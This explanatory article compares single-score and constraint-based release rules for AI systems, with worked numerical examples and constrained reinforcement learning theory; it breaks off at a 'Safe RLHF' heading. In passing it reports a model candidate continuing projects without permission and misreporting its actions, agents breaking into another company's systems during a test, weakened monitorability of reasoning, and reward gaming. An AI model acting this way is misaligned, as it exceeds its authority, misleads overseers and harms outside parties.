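# Approving changes to AI systems: a single score or separate constraints

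## What does a team decide when it approves a change to an AI system?

A team reviewing a change to an AI system decides whether a new version (the candidate) may replace the version people already use (the incumbent). The team can ship the candidate, hold it for more work or testing, or reject it. The release rule is the stated procedure for choosing among these outcomes based on measurements of the candidate.

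The decision is hard because new versions are rarely better in every respect. When OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) listed many gains over the previous model, including better resistance to misuse. It also reported that monitors had become less able to detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning. OpenAI released the model despite this loss, but it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had also improved in some areas. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, that candidate sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission and gave users inaccurate accounts of its actions. OpenAI had to choose between a model that persists when a task gets hard and one that reliably stops at the limits of its authority. It eventually rejected the candidate and released a different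 version in November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports.

### What counts as a change

The change may be a new model with new weights, the numbers a model learns in training. More often, it is further training of an existing model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Such an update often combines many small adjustments that engineers tested separately.

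A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added a line to the system prompt of its programming assistant Claude Code. A system prompt contains the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The new line set limits of 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After users complained, engineers ran a broader set of tests and found a 3% drop on one of them, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company removed the line four days after shipping it.

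Changing even a single setting can matter. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long pauses made the program look frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting had produced slightly weaker results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Users preferred the stronger results, and Anthropic restored the old default about five weeks later.

Instructions can even change by accident. In July 2025 an update to code upstream of the chatbot Grok restored discarded instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before the team disabled the bot. A rule that covers only new models would not have required a review of this update.

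Adding tools or changing safety filters also changes an AI system. A model that could only draft emails can do new kinds of damage once it can send them, even with the same weights. OpenAI describes its protection against misuse as several layers: refusals trained into the model, separate classifiers that look for dangerous activity, and later detection of abuse. A team that loosens one of those classifiers gives its users a different system, although the model is identical.

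Companies also look for cheaper or faster ways to serve a model, which means running it on hardware to answer requests. They intend these changes to leave the model's answers unaffected, but sometimes the answers change anyway. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent some requests to servers with the wrong configuration. The fault affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. In a separate case, a fast approximate method for finding the most probable next word sometimes returned completely wrong results.

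When a provider updates its model, it also changes the systems that other businesses have built on that model, and it may do so without notice. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li argue in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) that these businesses need their own release rules. In their trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect an unannounced update. But chance could also explain the failure, because the trial used only 25 prompts, with three to five runs of each, and a model can give different answers to the same prompt even without an update.

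### The stages of review

A review usually starts with offline tests, in which engineers run the candidate on fixed sets of tasks without real users. OpenAI used such tests in 2025 to measure skills like mathematics and coding as well as the model's personality. Safety tests check for harmful behaviour, and for the most advanced models they include red teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Expert testers also spend long sessions with the candidate and may notice problems that no existing test covers.

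If the candidate still looks good, the company tries it on a small number of users. In an A/B test, one random group gets the candidate while another keeps the incumbent, and analysts compare the two. A staged rollout then gradually widens access. Anthropic starts with small "canary" groups. For changes that might make Claude Code less capable, it has also promised soak periods, which require a change to run for some time before it goes further.

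The last stage is rollback, the return to the incumbent when something goes wrong. Rollback takes time. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to withdraw an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. It also restores only the software, so it can't undo harm the candidate has already done, such as leaking a customer's records.

This order makes sense as long as a model can do little harm before it has users, which is no longer true of models that act on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now separates three stages: research in closed environments, use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage, so the team approves the same model more than once, each time for wider access.

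### Training rewards and release rules

Teams use numbers both to train a model and to decide whether to release it, and the two uses are easy to confuse. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, a reward function scores the model's responses, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward usually combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI explains that how much each signal counts relative to the others shapes the finished model's behaviour. The release rule applies after training, when the team decides what to do with the candidate model.

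If a team raises the weight on safety in the training reward and retrains, it gets a new candidate, whereas raising that weight in the release rule can only change how the existing candidates rank. A heavy penalty for violations during training does not guarantee any particular rate of violations in the trained model. The team still has to measure that rate, preferably with tests not used in training, because a model can learn to score well on a reward in ways its designers did not want.

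A team doesn't have to use the same kind of rule for training and release. The usual training methods need one number for each response to determine which responses to make more likely. A release decision doesn't need a single number, so a team can train on a weighted sum and release on separate requirements.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) gives a complete example of a release rule for a marketing assistant. The rule has five requirements, which include success on at least 80% of tasks, a pass on at least 95% of safety tests and a source in at least 80% of the answers that need one. A version that meets all five goes ahead. If any measurement falls below 70% of its required value, the team rejects the version. Otherwise, the team puts the version on hold and engineers investigate. The lower limit is lenient on safety, since a version that failed 30% of the safety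 tests would only go on hold.

Over 38 test runs, the rule marked two versions for rejection. Maiorano then removed the requirements one at a time and found that both versions would have passed without the one on sources, because they met the other four, including the one on safety. This result comes from one system and one developer, but it illustrates that a release rule can catch only the problems a team has chosen to measure.

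### Four candidates, two metrics

An objective is an outcome the team wants, such as few severe harms. A metric is a measurement that stands in for the objective, and it may do so badly. Suppose a team runs an AI agent that does office work. The team's two objectives are that the agent completes its tasks and that it does no serious damage. The first metric is the percentage of test tasks the agent completes. The second is the number of severe violations per 10,000 tasks, such as deleting customer records without permission. The team has four candidates. All the numbers are fictional.

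| Version | Task success (%) | Severe violations per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 76 | 5 |
| A | 90 | 10 |
| B | 81 | 4 |
| C | 78 | 1 |
| D | 60 | 0.9 |

B and C are better than the incumbent on both metrics, so on these metrics the team has no reason to keep the incumbent. From A to D, task success and the violation rate both fall at every step, so choosing between any two candidates means trading task success against violations. Economists call an option Pareto-efficient when no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. All four candidates are Pareto-efficient. To choose which one to ship, the team has to decide how much task success it would give up to avoid a violation, and measuring the same four candidates more precisely would not settle that.

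Whether a change counts as a "Pareto improvement" depends on which metrics are included. OpenAI reported one for GPT-6 Astra on two measures, handling dangerous requests safely and avoiding needless refusals. If monitorability had been included, the new model would not have been better on every measure.

### Three families of rule

One family of methods combines all the metrics into a single score, usually a weighted sum, which mathematicians call scalarisation. Here the team would multiply the number of violations by a weight and subtract the result from the task success. A has the highest score with a small weight, C with a larger one, and D with a very large one. No weight gives B the highest score. Using a single score makes the team state its trade-off openly and always produces a ranking. However, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) point out in *Risk-aware product decisions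 in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, from their experience at the music service Spotify, that organisations take a long time to agree on the weights. They add that staff may struggle to understand a result that combines several outcomes in a complicated formula.

Another family of methods keeps the metrics separate. The team sets a constraint, a requirement that must hold whatever else improves, with a threshold that candidates must meet. It then chooses the candidate that does best on the main objective among those that pass. With a limit of 5 violations per 10,000 tasks, A fails and the team ships B, which has the highest task success of the remaining candidates. A constraint is a hard gate if failing it blocks the release. Chishti and colleagues recommend a separate gate for each category of risk, because a good overall score can hide a failure in one of them. For an assistant that writes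 code, they suggest a pass rate above 95% on database tasks, correct formatting every time and no security violations. Setting the thresholds still involves trade-offs. *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises teams to identify which metrics conflict, set a limit for each and record the reasons.

Setting a threshold therefore involves a tradeoff with the main objective. The weight on the constraint, called the Lagrange multiplier, is how much of that objective the team gives up for each unit by which it tightens the limit. If lowering the limit from 5 permitted violations to 4 reduces task success by half a percentage point, the multiplier is about half a point per violation.

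The strictest family uses a lexicographic order with safety first, so the team compares the candidates on safety alone and looks at task success only if two of them tie. The team ships D, because 0.9 violations is fewer than 1. Compared with shipping C, this avoids one severe violation in every 100,000 tasks but lowers task success by 18 percentage points. Some people would accept that trade-off if the violation could kill someone, but hardly anybody would accept it to prevent a lost calendar entry.

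### Margins and mistakes

A team may also want to protect a metric that the change does not need to improve, called a guardrail metric. At Spotify, developers of a feature meant to increase music listening might check that it does not greatly reduce podcast listening. The non-inferiority margin is the largest worsening that the team will tolerate. If the margin is 1%, the data must give good evidence that podcast listening has not fallen by 1% or more. Failing to detect a fall is not enough, because a small test might miss a large fall.

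The table above treats each rate as known, but a real team can only estimate it from a limited number of tasks. Candidate B might show 4 violations per 10,000 in testing but have a true rate of 6. Shipping it under a limit of 5 would be a false approval, the release of a candidate that actually breaks the rule. The opposite mistake is a false rejection, which means blocking a candidate that actually satisfies the rule, perhaps because of an unlucky run of tests. Schultzberg and colleagues argue that a company can control how often it makes either mistake only if it specifies beforehand which results lead to which decision.

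## Can one number decide whether a change ships?

Companies that test many changes often try to judge them all by one number, which engineers who run online experiments call the overall evaluation criterion. In their 2020 book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Ron Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu explain how to build one by scaling each important metric to the same range, giving it a weight and adding up the results. Managers settle the trade-offs once, when they agree on the weights. Teams can then make consistent decisions without asking a manager each time, and a computer can try many settings and keep the one that scores highest. Spotify, by contrast, applies a written rule to several separate metrics.

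One of the book's examples is Amazon, which once judged its marketing emails by how much the recipients spent. Sending more emails raised this number, even as annoyed customers unsubscribed. The company then began subtracting the estimated future income it lost with each person who unsubscribed. Even with that loss estimated at a few dollars per person, more than half of the email campaigns did more harm than good.

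Amazon could estimate this weight because both sides of the trade-off were measured in money. Nobody can look up how many completed office tasks make up for one deleted customer record. When a team can't agree on weights, Kohavi and colleagues suggest shipping changes that improve some key metrics and worsen none, rejecting those that only make metrics worse, and discussing the mixed cases one by one. After enough discussions, the team may be able to work out which weights its decisions imply.

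### The argument from expected utility

There is also a mathematical argument for a single scale. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximising the average of one number, called utility. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate the conditions, which apply to lotteries as well as to certain outcomes:

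- **Completeness:** given any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** a person who likes C at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, likes C at least as much as A.
- **Independence:** a person who prefers C to A also prefers a coin toss between C and some other option to the same toss between A and that option.
- **Continuity:** if C is better than B and B is better than A, some lottery between C and A is exactly as good as B.

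A release resembles a lottery because nobody knows in advance which tasks will succeed and which will cause damage. If the team's preferences among candidates meet all four conditions, some single score ranks the candidates in the same order, even if the team never writes that score down. Supporters of a single score can add that a team still makes the trade-off when it refuses to name a weight. For example, a team that ships A instead of C accepts nine more severe violations per 10,000 tasks in return for more completed work.

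The theorem guarantees a number for each outcome, but this number need not be a weighted sum of the metrics the team collects. A weighted sum is right if every violation does the same amount of harm, but not if the tenth does more harm than the first, for example because customers start to leave.

### What a weighted sum can select

Written out, the weighted sum for the four candidates is

score = task success − λ × violations

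where λ (lambda) is the weight on severe violations per 10,000 tasks. One percentage point of task success is 100 tasks in every 10,000, so a weight of 1 makes one severe violation as bad as 100 failed tasks.

| Version | λ = 1 | λ = 4/3 | λ = 2 | λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 71 | 69.3 | 66 | −924 |
| A | 80 | 76.7 | 70 | −1,910 |
| B | 77 | 75.7 | 73 | −719 |
| C | 77 | 76.7 | 76 | −122 |
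| D | 59.1 | 58.8 | 58.2 | −120 |

A's task success is 12 points higher than C's, but A causes nine more violations. The two tie when 12 = 9λ, or λ = 4/3, and C scores higher than A only above that weight. D's task success is 18 points lower than C's, and it causes only a tenth of a violation fewer, so it overtakes C only when λ exceeds 180. A team that ships D under this formula must regard one severe violation as worse than 18,000 failed tasks.

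B never wins, because it would need a λ above 1.5 to beat A and below 1 to beat C. This is a problem for the plan to work out weights from past decisions, because managers could reasonably choose B, and no weight in this formula would reproduce that choice.

A graph shows why, with violations on the horizontal axis and task success on the vertical axis. All points with the same score lie on a straight line with slope λ. The winner is the last candidate this line touches as it slides towards higher success and fewer violations. The line through A and C has a slope of 4/3 and passes through 82% task success at 4 violations. B has only 81%, so it lies just below that line, and whatever the value of λ, A or C scores higher. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) state the general result in *Scalar reward is not enough*: where the curve of best available trade-offs bends inward, no linear weighting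 gives the options in the bend the highest score.

Someone who trusts the weighted sum could answer that B is inferior to a mixture of A and C. If the team sent a random third of all tasks to A and the rest to C, the mixture would on average complete 82% of tasks with 4 violations per 10,000, which is better than B. This answer works only if the team is able and willing to run both versions. A has twice the incumbent's violation rate, and the customers whose tasks went to A would bear that risk.

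A nonlinear score can select B. Suppose the team squares the number of violations before multiplying by a weight:

score = task success − μ × violations²

B now scores highest for any μ between about 0.11 and 0.2. At 0.15, B scores 78.6, C 77.9, A 75 and D 59.9. Because of the squaring, each additional violation lowers the score more than the one before. At this weight, the second violation subtracts 0.45 points and the tenth subtracts 2.85.

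The team could also ignore the first 5 violations and subtract 2 points for each one after that. A then drops to 80 points and B wins with 81. The larger the penalty, the more this score behaves like a threshold. Both formulas are still single scores, but they are harder to discuss because managers can no longer debate one penalty that applies to every violation.

### Changing the units changes the weight

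Suppose the team chooses λ = 2, so C wins. Later, an engineer changes the dashboard to show violations per 1,000 tasks, and nobody updates the formula. A's 10 violations become 1 and C's single violation becomes 0.1, so safety has a tenth of its former weight in the score. A now wins, with 88 points to C's 77.8.

Scaling every metric to a range from 0 to 1 prevents this mistake, but it can introduce another if the team uses its best and worst candidates as the ends of the range. With equal weights on the scaled metrics, C wins among the original four. Adding a fifth candidate that nobody would ship, with 70% task success and 40 violations per 10,000, stretches the violation scale so far that the difference between A and C looks small, and A wins. The team can avoid this by fixing the ends of each range before it sees the candidates.

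People who train models face the same problem when they combine rewards. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes agents that search for information to answer questions. Their reward is a score for the answer plus 0.25 times a bonus for progress in finding relevant material. The score and the bonus each range from 0 to 1, so a fully correct answer always earns a higher reward than a completely wrong one, however good the search was. To choose the weight, the researchers tried several values on thousands of saved attempts and counted how often the bonus reversed the ranking of two answers. A release team could do the same with its past candidates to see which earlier decisions a new weight would overturn.

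### The "reward is enough" dispute

Researchers in reinforcement learning have argued about a larger version of this question, whether a single reward can express everything an agent should pursue. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that intelligence can arise from maximising one reward in a rich environment. A squirrel that only tries to reduce its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them and remember where they are. One of the paper's main examples was AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and discovered new opening moves. The paper added that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. It treated learning with several separate objectives as a special case of maximising one reward, and argued that a method that solves the general problem will also solve the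 special cases.

Vamplew and colleagues replied that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They also pointed to practical drawbacks of merging objectives early. An agent that has learned from one combined reward must learn again when its owners' priorities change, while an agent that tracks each objective can adapt almost at once. After an accident, separate values also let investigators see which objective the agent sacrificed and what a different trade-off would have led to.

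Vamplew and colleagues were most worried about safety. Silver and colleagues had imagined an agent that gets a reward for every round pebble it collects and, to collect more, learns to use tools, persuade people and build a company. Vamplew and colleagues compared this example to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips.

Much of this dispute does not apply to release decisions. Silver and colleagues were trying to explain intelligence, and they could be right about that even if a single score is a poor way to approve software. The inward bend in the trade-off curve is a problem for weighted sums, but other single scores, such as one with a squared penalty, can avoid it.

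In reinforcement learning this solution is harder to use, because rewards arrive step by step and the agent adds them up. A penalty that grows with the total number of violations requires remembering all the earlier ones. Bowling and colleagues show that a reward based only on the latest step exists if preferences meet a fifth condition, which concerns how adding a step to the start of two futures changes the comparison between them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that rewards of this kind cannot express some tasks and gives efficient methods for checking whether they can express a particular one. A release team doesn't have this problem, because it sees the totals before it computes a score.

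The objections to the four conditions apply to release decisions. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that anyone who writes down a reward function accepts all four, including completeness. Yet some philosophers doubt that values such as happiness and justice can always be compared. Indifference does not solve this problem, because a person who is indifferent has compared two things and found them equally good. Continuity fails for anyone who puts safety strictly first, because that person would not accept even a slight increase in violations for any gain in task success.

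The team must still ship A, B, C or D, or keep the incumbent, and that choice ranks one version above the others. But a forced choice is weak evidence of a stable preference. The same managers might choose differently next month, and then no fixed score would describe both decisions. Abel and colleagues ask researchers to know what they are assuming when they use single rewards and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, but not to give up single rewards.

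### Four conditions for using a single score

*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) accepts a single score when the objectives can be measured, compared on a common scale and legitimately traded off against each other, and are stable across contexts. The paper is mainly about how a model should choose its actions, but a release team can apply the same conditions to its candidates.

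An objective is measurable if tests can capture it, as when code either passes its tests or fails. Objectives are commensurable if they share a unit, such as money in the case of Amazon's emails. Stability means the same weights suit every situation in which people will use the system. Objectives are legitimately tradeable if it is acceptable to give up some of one for more of the other. A company may reasonably make answers slower for its users to make them more accurate, but Zhou and colleagues argue that a helpful answer does not make a privacy violation acceptable.

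A small example proves that a score can fail however carefully a team chooses its weights. Suppose two customers want to use the office agent. One runs it on a copy of old data, where a deletion does no harm. The other is a hospital that runs it on live patient records. Candidate A's measured task success and violation rate are the same for both customers, and so are candidate C's. The first customer should prefer A and the hospital should prefer C, but a formula that uses only these two metrics must rank the candidates the same way both times, so it will be wrong for one customer. The team could include whether the data is live in the formula, for instance by using a different weight for live data, but first it has to notice that this matters.

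Zhou and colleagues also turn the question into something a team can test. A single score is good enough for a task if it passes three checks:

- It ranks the options in nearly the same order as the responsible people or institution would.
- The option with the highest score rarely breaks a requirement that applies in that situation.
- Both results hold up under stress, for example when users try to trick the system.

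A release team could apply the first check by asking reviewers to rank past candidates without seeing their scores. This assumes the reviewers agree. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn that people who judge AI behaviour may disagree for good reasons, such as different expertise or professional norms. In that case there is no single human ranking for the score to match, and averaging the reviewers' answers would hide the disagreement.

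### Facebook's score for social interaction

In 2018 Facebook reorganised its News Feed around "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published the point system from internal documents. Before adjusting for the relationship between the people involved, Facebook gave a like one point, a reaction or a share without text five, and a significant comment 30, although an argument could produce significant comments as easily as good news could.

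Facebook also used MSI to judge proposed changes to the feed. Its researchers had found that favouring posts that long chains of people were likely to reshare spread false and divisive material. The company stopped favouring such posts on political and health topics, and staff proposed doing the same more widely. According to an internal note from April 2020, Mark Zuckerberg was unwilling to launch the wider change if it meant a material loss of MSI. In this case the engagement score worked much like a hard gate that a safety improvement had to pass.

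A Facebook spokesman replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which were growing long before the company existed. An executive said that people will exploit any system that optimises for something, and that Facebook had a team working to limit this. The note is one employee's account, so it can't show everything that Zuckerberg considered, but it does show that staff saw a fall in MSI as a reason to reject a change.

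### Scores that guide automatic improvement

An automated system needs a score even more than a company does, because no manager settles the trade-offs at each step. In 2025 Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison built the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a program that edits its own code. After each edit, it runs a set of tests and computes a score. The highest-scoring version so far then makes the next edit.

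Benchmark results make up half of this score, and cost and time make up a quarter each. The cost part falls from its full value to zero as the cost rises to $10, and the time part does the same over 300 seconds. With these weights, saving $4 counts as much as raising the benchmark result by 20 percentage points. The agent's success rate rose from 17% to 53% on a sample of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems. The score had no term for safety. Instead, a separate model watched the agent work and could stop it.

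*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) describes a similar system that includes safety in its score. The system improves a harness, the program that writes a model's prompts, passes on its requests and reads its answers. Claude Code rewrites the harness about 100 times for most kinds of task, and a rewrite replaces the current version only if it raises the score. The score adds accuracy and safety with equal weight and subtracts a penalty for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Using 1,000 fewer tokens counts as much as one more percentage point of accuracy. Before it computes a score, the system rejects any harness that contains forbidden commands.

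The safety metric is itself a weighted sum, based half on how often the model refuses unsafe requests and half on how often it helps with harmless ones. This prevents a model from earning a perfect score by refusing everything. But a model that refuses every request and one that obeys every request would both score 0.5, although they pose very different risks.

Mukherjee and Tanjim compared several versions of the system. To summarise three objectives without choosing weights, they used the hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible results a version matches or beats. A larger hypervolume is better, but its size still depends on how the researchers scale each objective.

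| Version | Task accuracy | Safety | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.539 | 0.781 | 0.481 |
| Claude Code sees only the single score | 0.539 | 0.754 | 0.447 |
| Accuracy first, then tokens | 0.520 | 0.735 | 0.425 |
| No safety instructions | 0.528 | 0.716 | 0.400 |
| Earlier system that optimises accuracy only | 0.478 | 0.569 | 0.362 |

Both versions accept or reject a harness using the same weighted score, so the gap between 0.481 and 0.447 doesn't show that separate objectives are better than a single score for making that decision. The versions differ in what Claude Code sees while it works. The full system gives it the accuracy, safety and token use for every test example, along with a record of what happened, while the other version gives it only the total. Task accuracy was the same, and safety was slightly lower without the details. The result suggests that a team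 can rank candidates by one number and still benefit from keeping the separate measurements for the engineers who fix problems.

A caption describes the figure of 0.400 as the loss from removing the safety objective, but that version still had safety in its score. It lacked only a file of safety instructions for Claude Code. In a smaller test on one kind of safety task, the system did 20% better without its task and safety instructions. The accuracy-only system is a closer test of removing safety from the score, and its safety result was much worse, but it also lacked the safety instructions. The study's error bars reflect differences among the 12 models tested, not repeated searches, so chance may explain some of the smaller gaps.

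It can be hard to tell what effect a weight has had. On a task of finding names in text, accuracy fell from 68.6% with the old harness to 56.2% with the new one. Mukherjee and Tanjim blame the token penalty, and accuracy recovered to 69.1% in a version without it. Yet by their own formula, a loss of 12 points would be worthwhile only if it saved about 12,000 tokens per example, and the new harness used more tokens than the old one, 633 against 408. The penalty may have steered the search towards a worse design, but the formula would still score that design below the old one.

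For their main comparison with other systems, Mukherjee and Tanjim used a different formula, which multiplies accuracy by safety and divides by the logarithm of the number of tokens. The safety figure is the same for every task, so a safer system gets a higher score even on tasks that have nothing to do with safety. On a set of legal questions, the new system used fewer tokens and scored 0.205 against the earlier system's 0.140, even though it was slightly less accurate (34.5% against 35.1%).

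To check whether the outcome depended on this formula, they ranked 14 systems in eight ways. Their own system came first every time on the test questions that a language model had written. On public benchmarks, it came first under three of the rankings, second under all four weighted sums, and third when they counted how many systems each one beat outright. A release team can run the same check before it relies on a score. For the office agent, the team would find that the winner changes from A to C when a severe violation counts for more than 133 failed tasks.

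## What does a constraint do that a weight does not?

With a limit on severe violations, the release rule for the office agent is

maximise task success, subject to violations ≤ 5 per 10,000 tasks

The answer is B, which no weighted sum could select.

Under this rule, violations up to the limit don't affect a candidate's ranking. A new candidate with 81.1% task success and exactly 5 violations would beat B, although the team would be accepting one additional severe violation for only ten more completed tasks. Above the limit, a candidate fails regardless of its task success. A candidate with 99% success and 6 violations would therefore fail, whereas under a weighted sum with λ = 2 it would score 87 points and ship ahead of all the others.

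A limit is also easier to state than a weight. People outside the team can understand "at most 5 per 10,000" and check whether a candidate meets it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) points out that engineers who train with weights can't easily predict what level of each metric a weight will produce. They may have to train many times to find a weight that gives the level they wanted.

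### Turning the limit into a price

Mathematicians often solve a constrained problem by replacing the limit with a price for breaking it. The price is the Lagrange multiplier λ, which can't be negative. Multiplying it by the number of violations above the limit and subtracting the result from task success gives a formula called the Lagrangian:

L = task success − λ × (violations − 5)

Suppose the team picks a candidate and an opponent then picks λ to make L as low as possible. If the team picks A, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower L without end by raising λ. If the team picks a candidate within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to task success. The team's best choice is therefore B, with L = 81, which is also the answer to the original problem.

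In the reverse order, the opponent has to name λ first. For a fixed λ, the term 5λ is the same for every candidate, so L ranks them exactly as the weighted sum does. The opponent wants the λ that makes the team's best result as low as possible. Finding this λ is called the dual problem.

| λ | A | B | C | D | Team's best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 81 | 78 | 60 | 90 |
| 1 | 85 | 82 | 82 | 64.1 | 85 |
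| 4/3 | 83.3 | 82.3 | 83.3 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
| 2 | 80 | 83 | 86 | 68.2 | 86 |

The incumbent scores 76 at every value of λ. The opponent's best choice is λ = 4/3, which limits the team's score to 83.3. The constrained problem gave 81, so the duality gap is 2.3 points. If the gap were zero, the team could reach the value of the constrained problem by choosing the right λ.

A computer can find the price by trial and error. It starts at λ = 0, picks the candidate with the highest L, and adjusts the price according to how far that candidate is from the limit:

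new λ = old λ + step size × (violations − 5)

If the result is negative, the computer sets λ to zero. With a step size of 0.1, A wins at first and λ rises to 0.5, 1 and then 1.5. At 1.5 C wins, and because C is 4 violations below the limit, λ drops to 1.1, where A wins again. λ then moves up and down around 4/3. In every nine steps, A wins four times and C five times, so the average number of violations is exactly 5. B never wins, and a team that stopped the procedure at the wrong moment would ship A.

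### When a weight and a limit agree

A weight and a limit select the same candidate if the winner of the weighted sum has exactly as many violations as the limit allows. With λ = 2, for example, C wins with 1 violation. C also wins if the team instead sets a limit of 1, because any rival within that limit has a lower weighted score than C and no more violations, so its task success must be lower.

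The two rules also agree if the candidate with the highest task success meets the limit. With a limit of 12 violations, the team would ship A, and the multiplier would be zero because the team wouldn't have to give up any task success to meet the limit.

By the same reasoning, any clear winner of a weighted sum also wins under some limit, but an option can win under a limit without winning under any weighted sum. Limits of 10, 4, 1 and 0.9 select A, B, C and D respectively, while a weighted sum can select only A, C or D.

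A score that subtracts 2 points for each violation above 5 also selects B, but it would no longer do so if a new candidate had 95% success and 6 violations. The penalty would then have to exceed 14 points to keep B ahead. The team would have to keep revising the penalty as candidates improved, whereas the limit could stay the same.

### Splitting the traffic

The duality gap disappears if the team may run two versions at once. Suppose a share p of tasks goes to A and the rest to C. The average number of violations per 10,000 tasks is

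10p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 9p

This equals 5 when p = 4/9. Average task success is then 4/9 × 90 + 5/9 × 78 = 83.3%, which is 2.3 points higher than B's, exactly the size of the gap. At λ = 4/3, A and C have the same L, so every split between them also has that L, and the best split is the one that exactly reaches the limit.

If the team raised the limit from 5 to 6, it could send 5/9 of tasks to A, and task success would rise to 84.7%. The gain is 4/3 of a percentage point, the same as λ.

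The average rate does not show which customers bear the risk. Out of 90,000 tasks, A handles 40,000 and causes 40 violations, while C handles 50,000 and causes 5. If each customer stays on one version, those on A face a rate of 10 per 10,000, twice the limit, and suffer eight of every nine violations. Assigning each task at random would be fairer, because every customer would face the same expected rate of 5 per 10,000, but the team would still be running A, which exceeds the limit on its own.

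"At most 5 per 10,000" can therefore apply to the average over all traffic or to each released model. The split between A and C satisfies the constraint on the average. If every released model has to meet the limit, A's share must be zero and B is the best choice. The team then gives up 2.3 points of task success to ensure that no customer gets a model with a rate of 10.

Even a limit set for each model applies to an average over tasks. B's rate of 4 violations per 10,000 could come entirely from one tenth of its tasks, such as those that involve deleting files, where the rate would be 40 per 10,000. The team would need a separate limit on those tasks to protect the people who rely on them.

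### Zero duality gap in reinforcement learning

A similar kind of mixing can happen inside a single model during training. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each situation. Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy that earns the most of one reward while its average totals of the other rewards stay above set levels. Paternain and colleagues proved that this problem has a zero duality gap if three assumptions hold:

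- All rewards are bounded, so no single step can earn or lose an unlimited amount.
- At least one policy meets every constraint with room to spare. Mathematicians call this Slater's condition.
- The agent may use any policy, including one that chooses its actions at random with any probabilities.

The proof resembles the traffic split. For any two policies, there is a third that visits each situation and takes each action as often, on average, as a mixture of the two would. So the curve of best available trade-offs can't bend inward, and no policy on it is in B's position.

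Real agents can't use every possible policy, because a neural network of a given size can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that the loss is small if the network can closely approximate any policy. Their bound grows in proportion to the approximation error and to 1/(1 − γ), where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. With γ = 0.99, the second term multiplies the error by 100. They concede that most networks used in this research may not be flexible enough to satisfy the assumption.

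The researchers tested the theory on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. The agent learned to take the longer, safe route. When the researchers made it treat large blocks of squares as one, the duality gap grew, and with the largest blocks the agent failed to learn a successful policy.

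A zero gap means that the right weight gives the right value, but training with that weight may still produce the wrong policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three locations. An agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two locations and as much time as possible at the other. Choosing at random between the two moves available at each location solves the problem. Yet no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that the agent learns this policy, just as λ = 4/3 leaves A and C tied without determining how to divide the traffic.

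The proposed solution is to keep adjusting the multipliers after training. The agent learns in training how to act for every setting of the multipliers. While it operates, the multipliers rise for requirements it has failed to meet and fall for those it has exceeded. Under stated assumptions, the agent's behaviour meets the constraints in the long run and comes close to the best possible reward. But at any moment, it may be following a policy that would break a constraint if the agent kept following it.

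The result also depends on knowing how the environment responds to the agent's actions. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which these responses are uncertain and the constraint must hold for every possibility. In this example, the duality gap is above zero unless the uncertainty disappears.

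The theorem is of little help for a release decision because it assumes that the agent may use any policy, while the team has only four finished candidates and the incumbent. Unless the team is willing to split its traffic, the gap of 2.3 points remains.

### Safe RLHF

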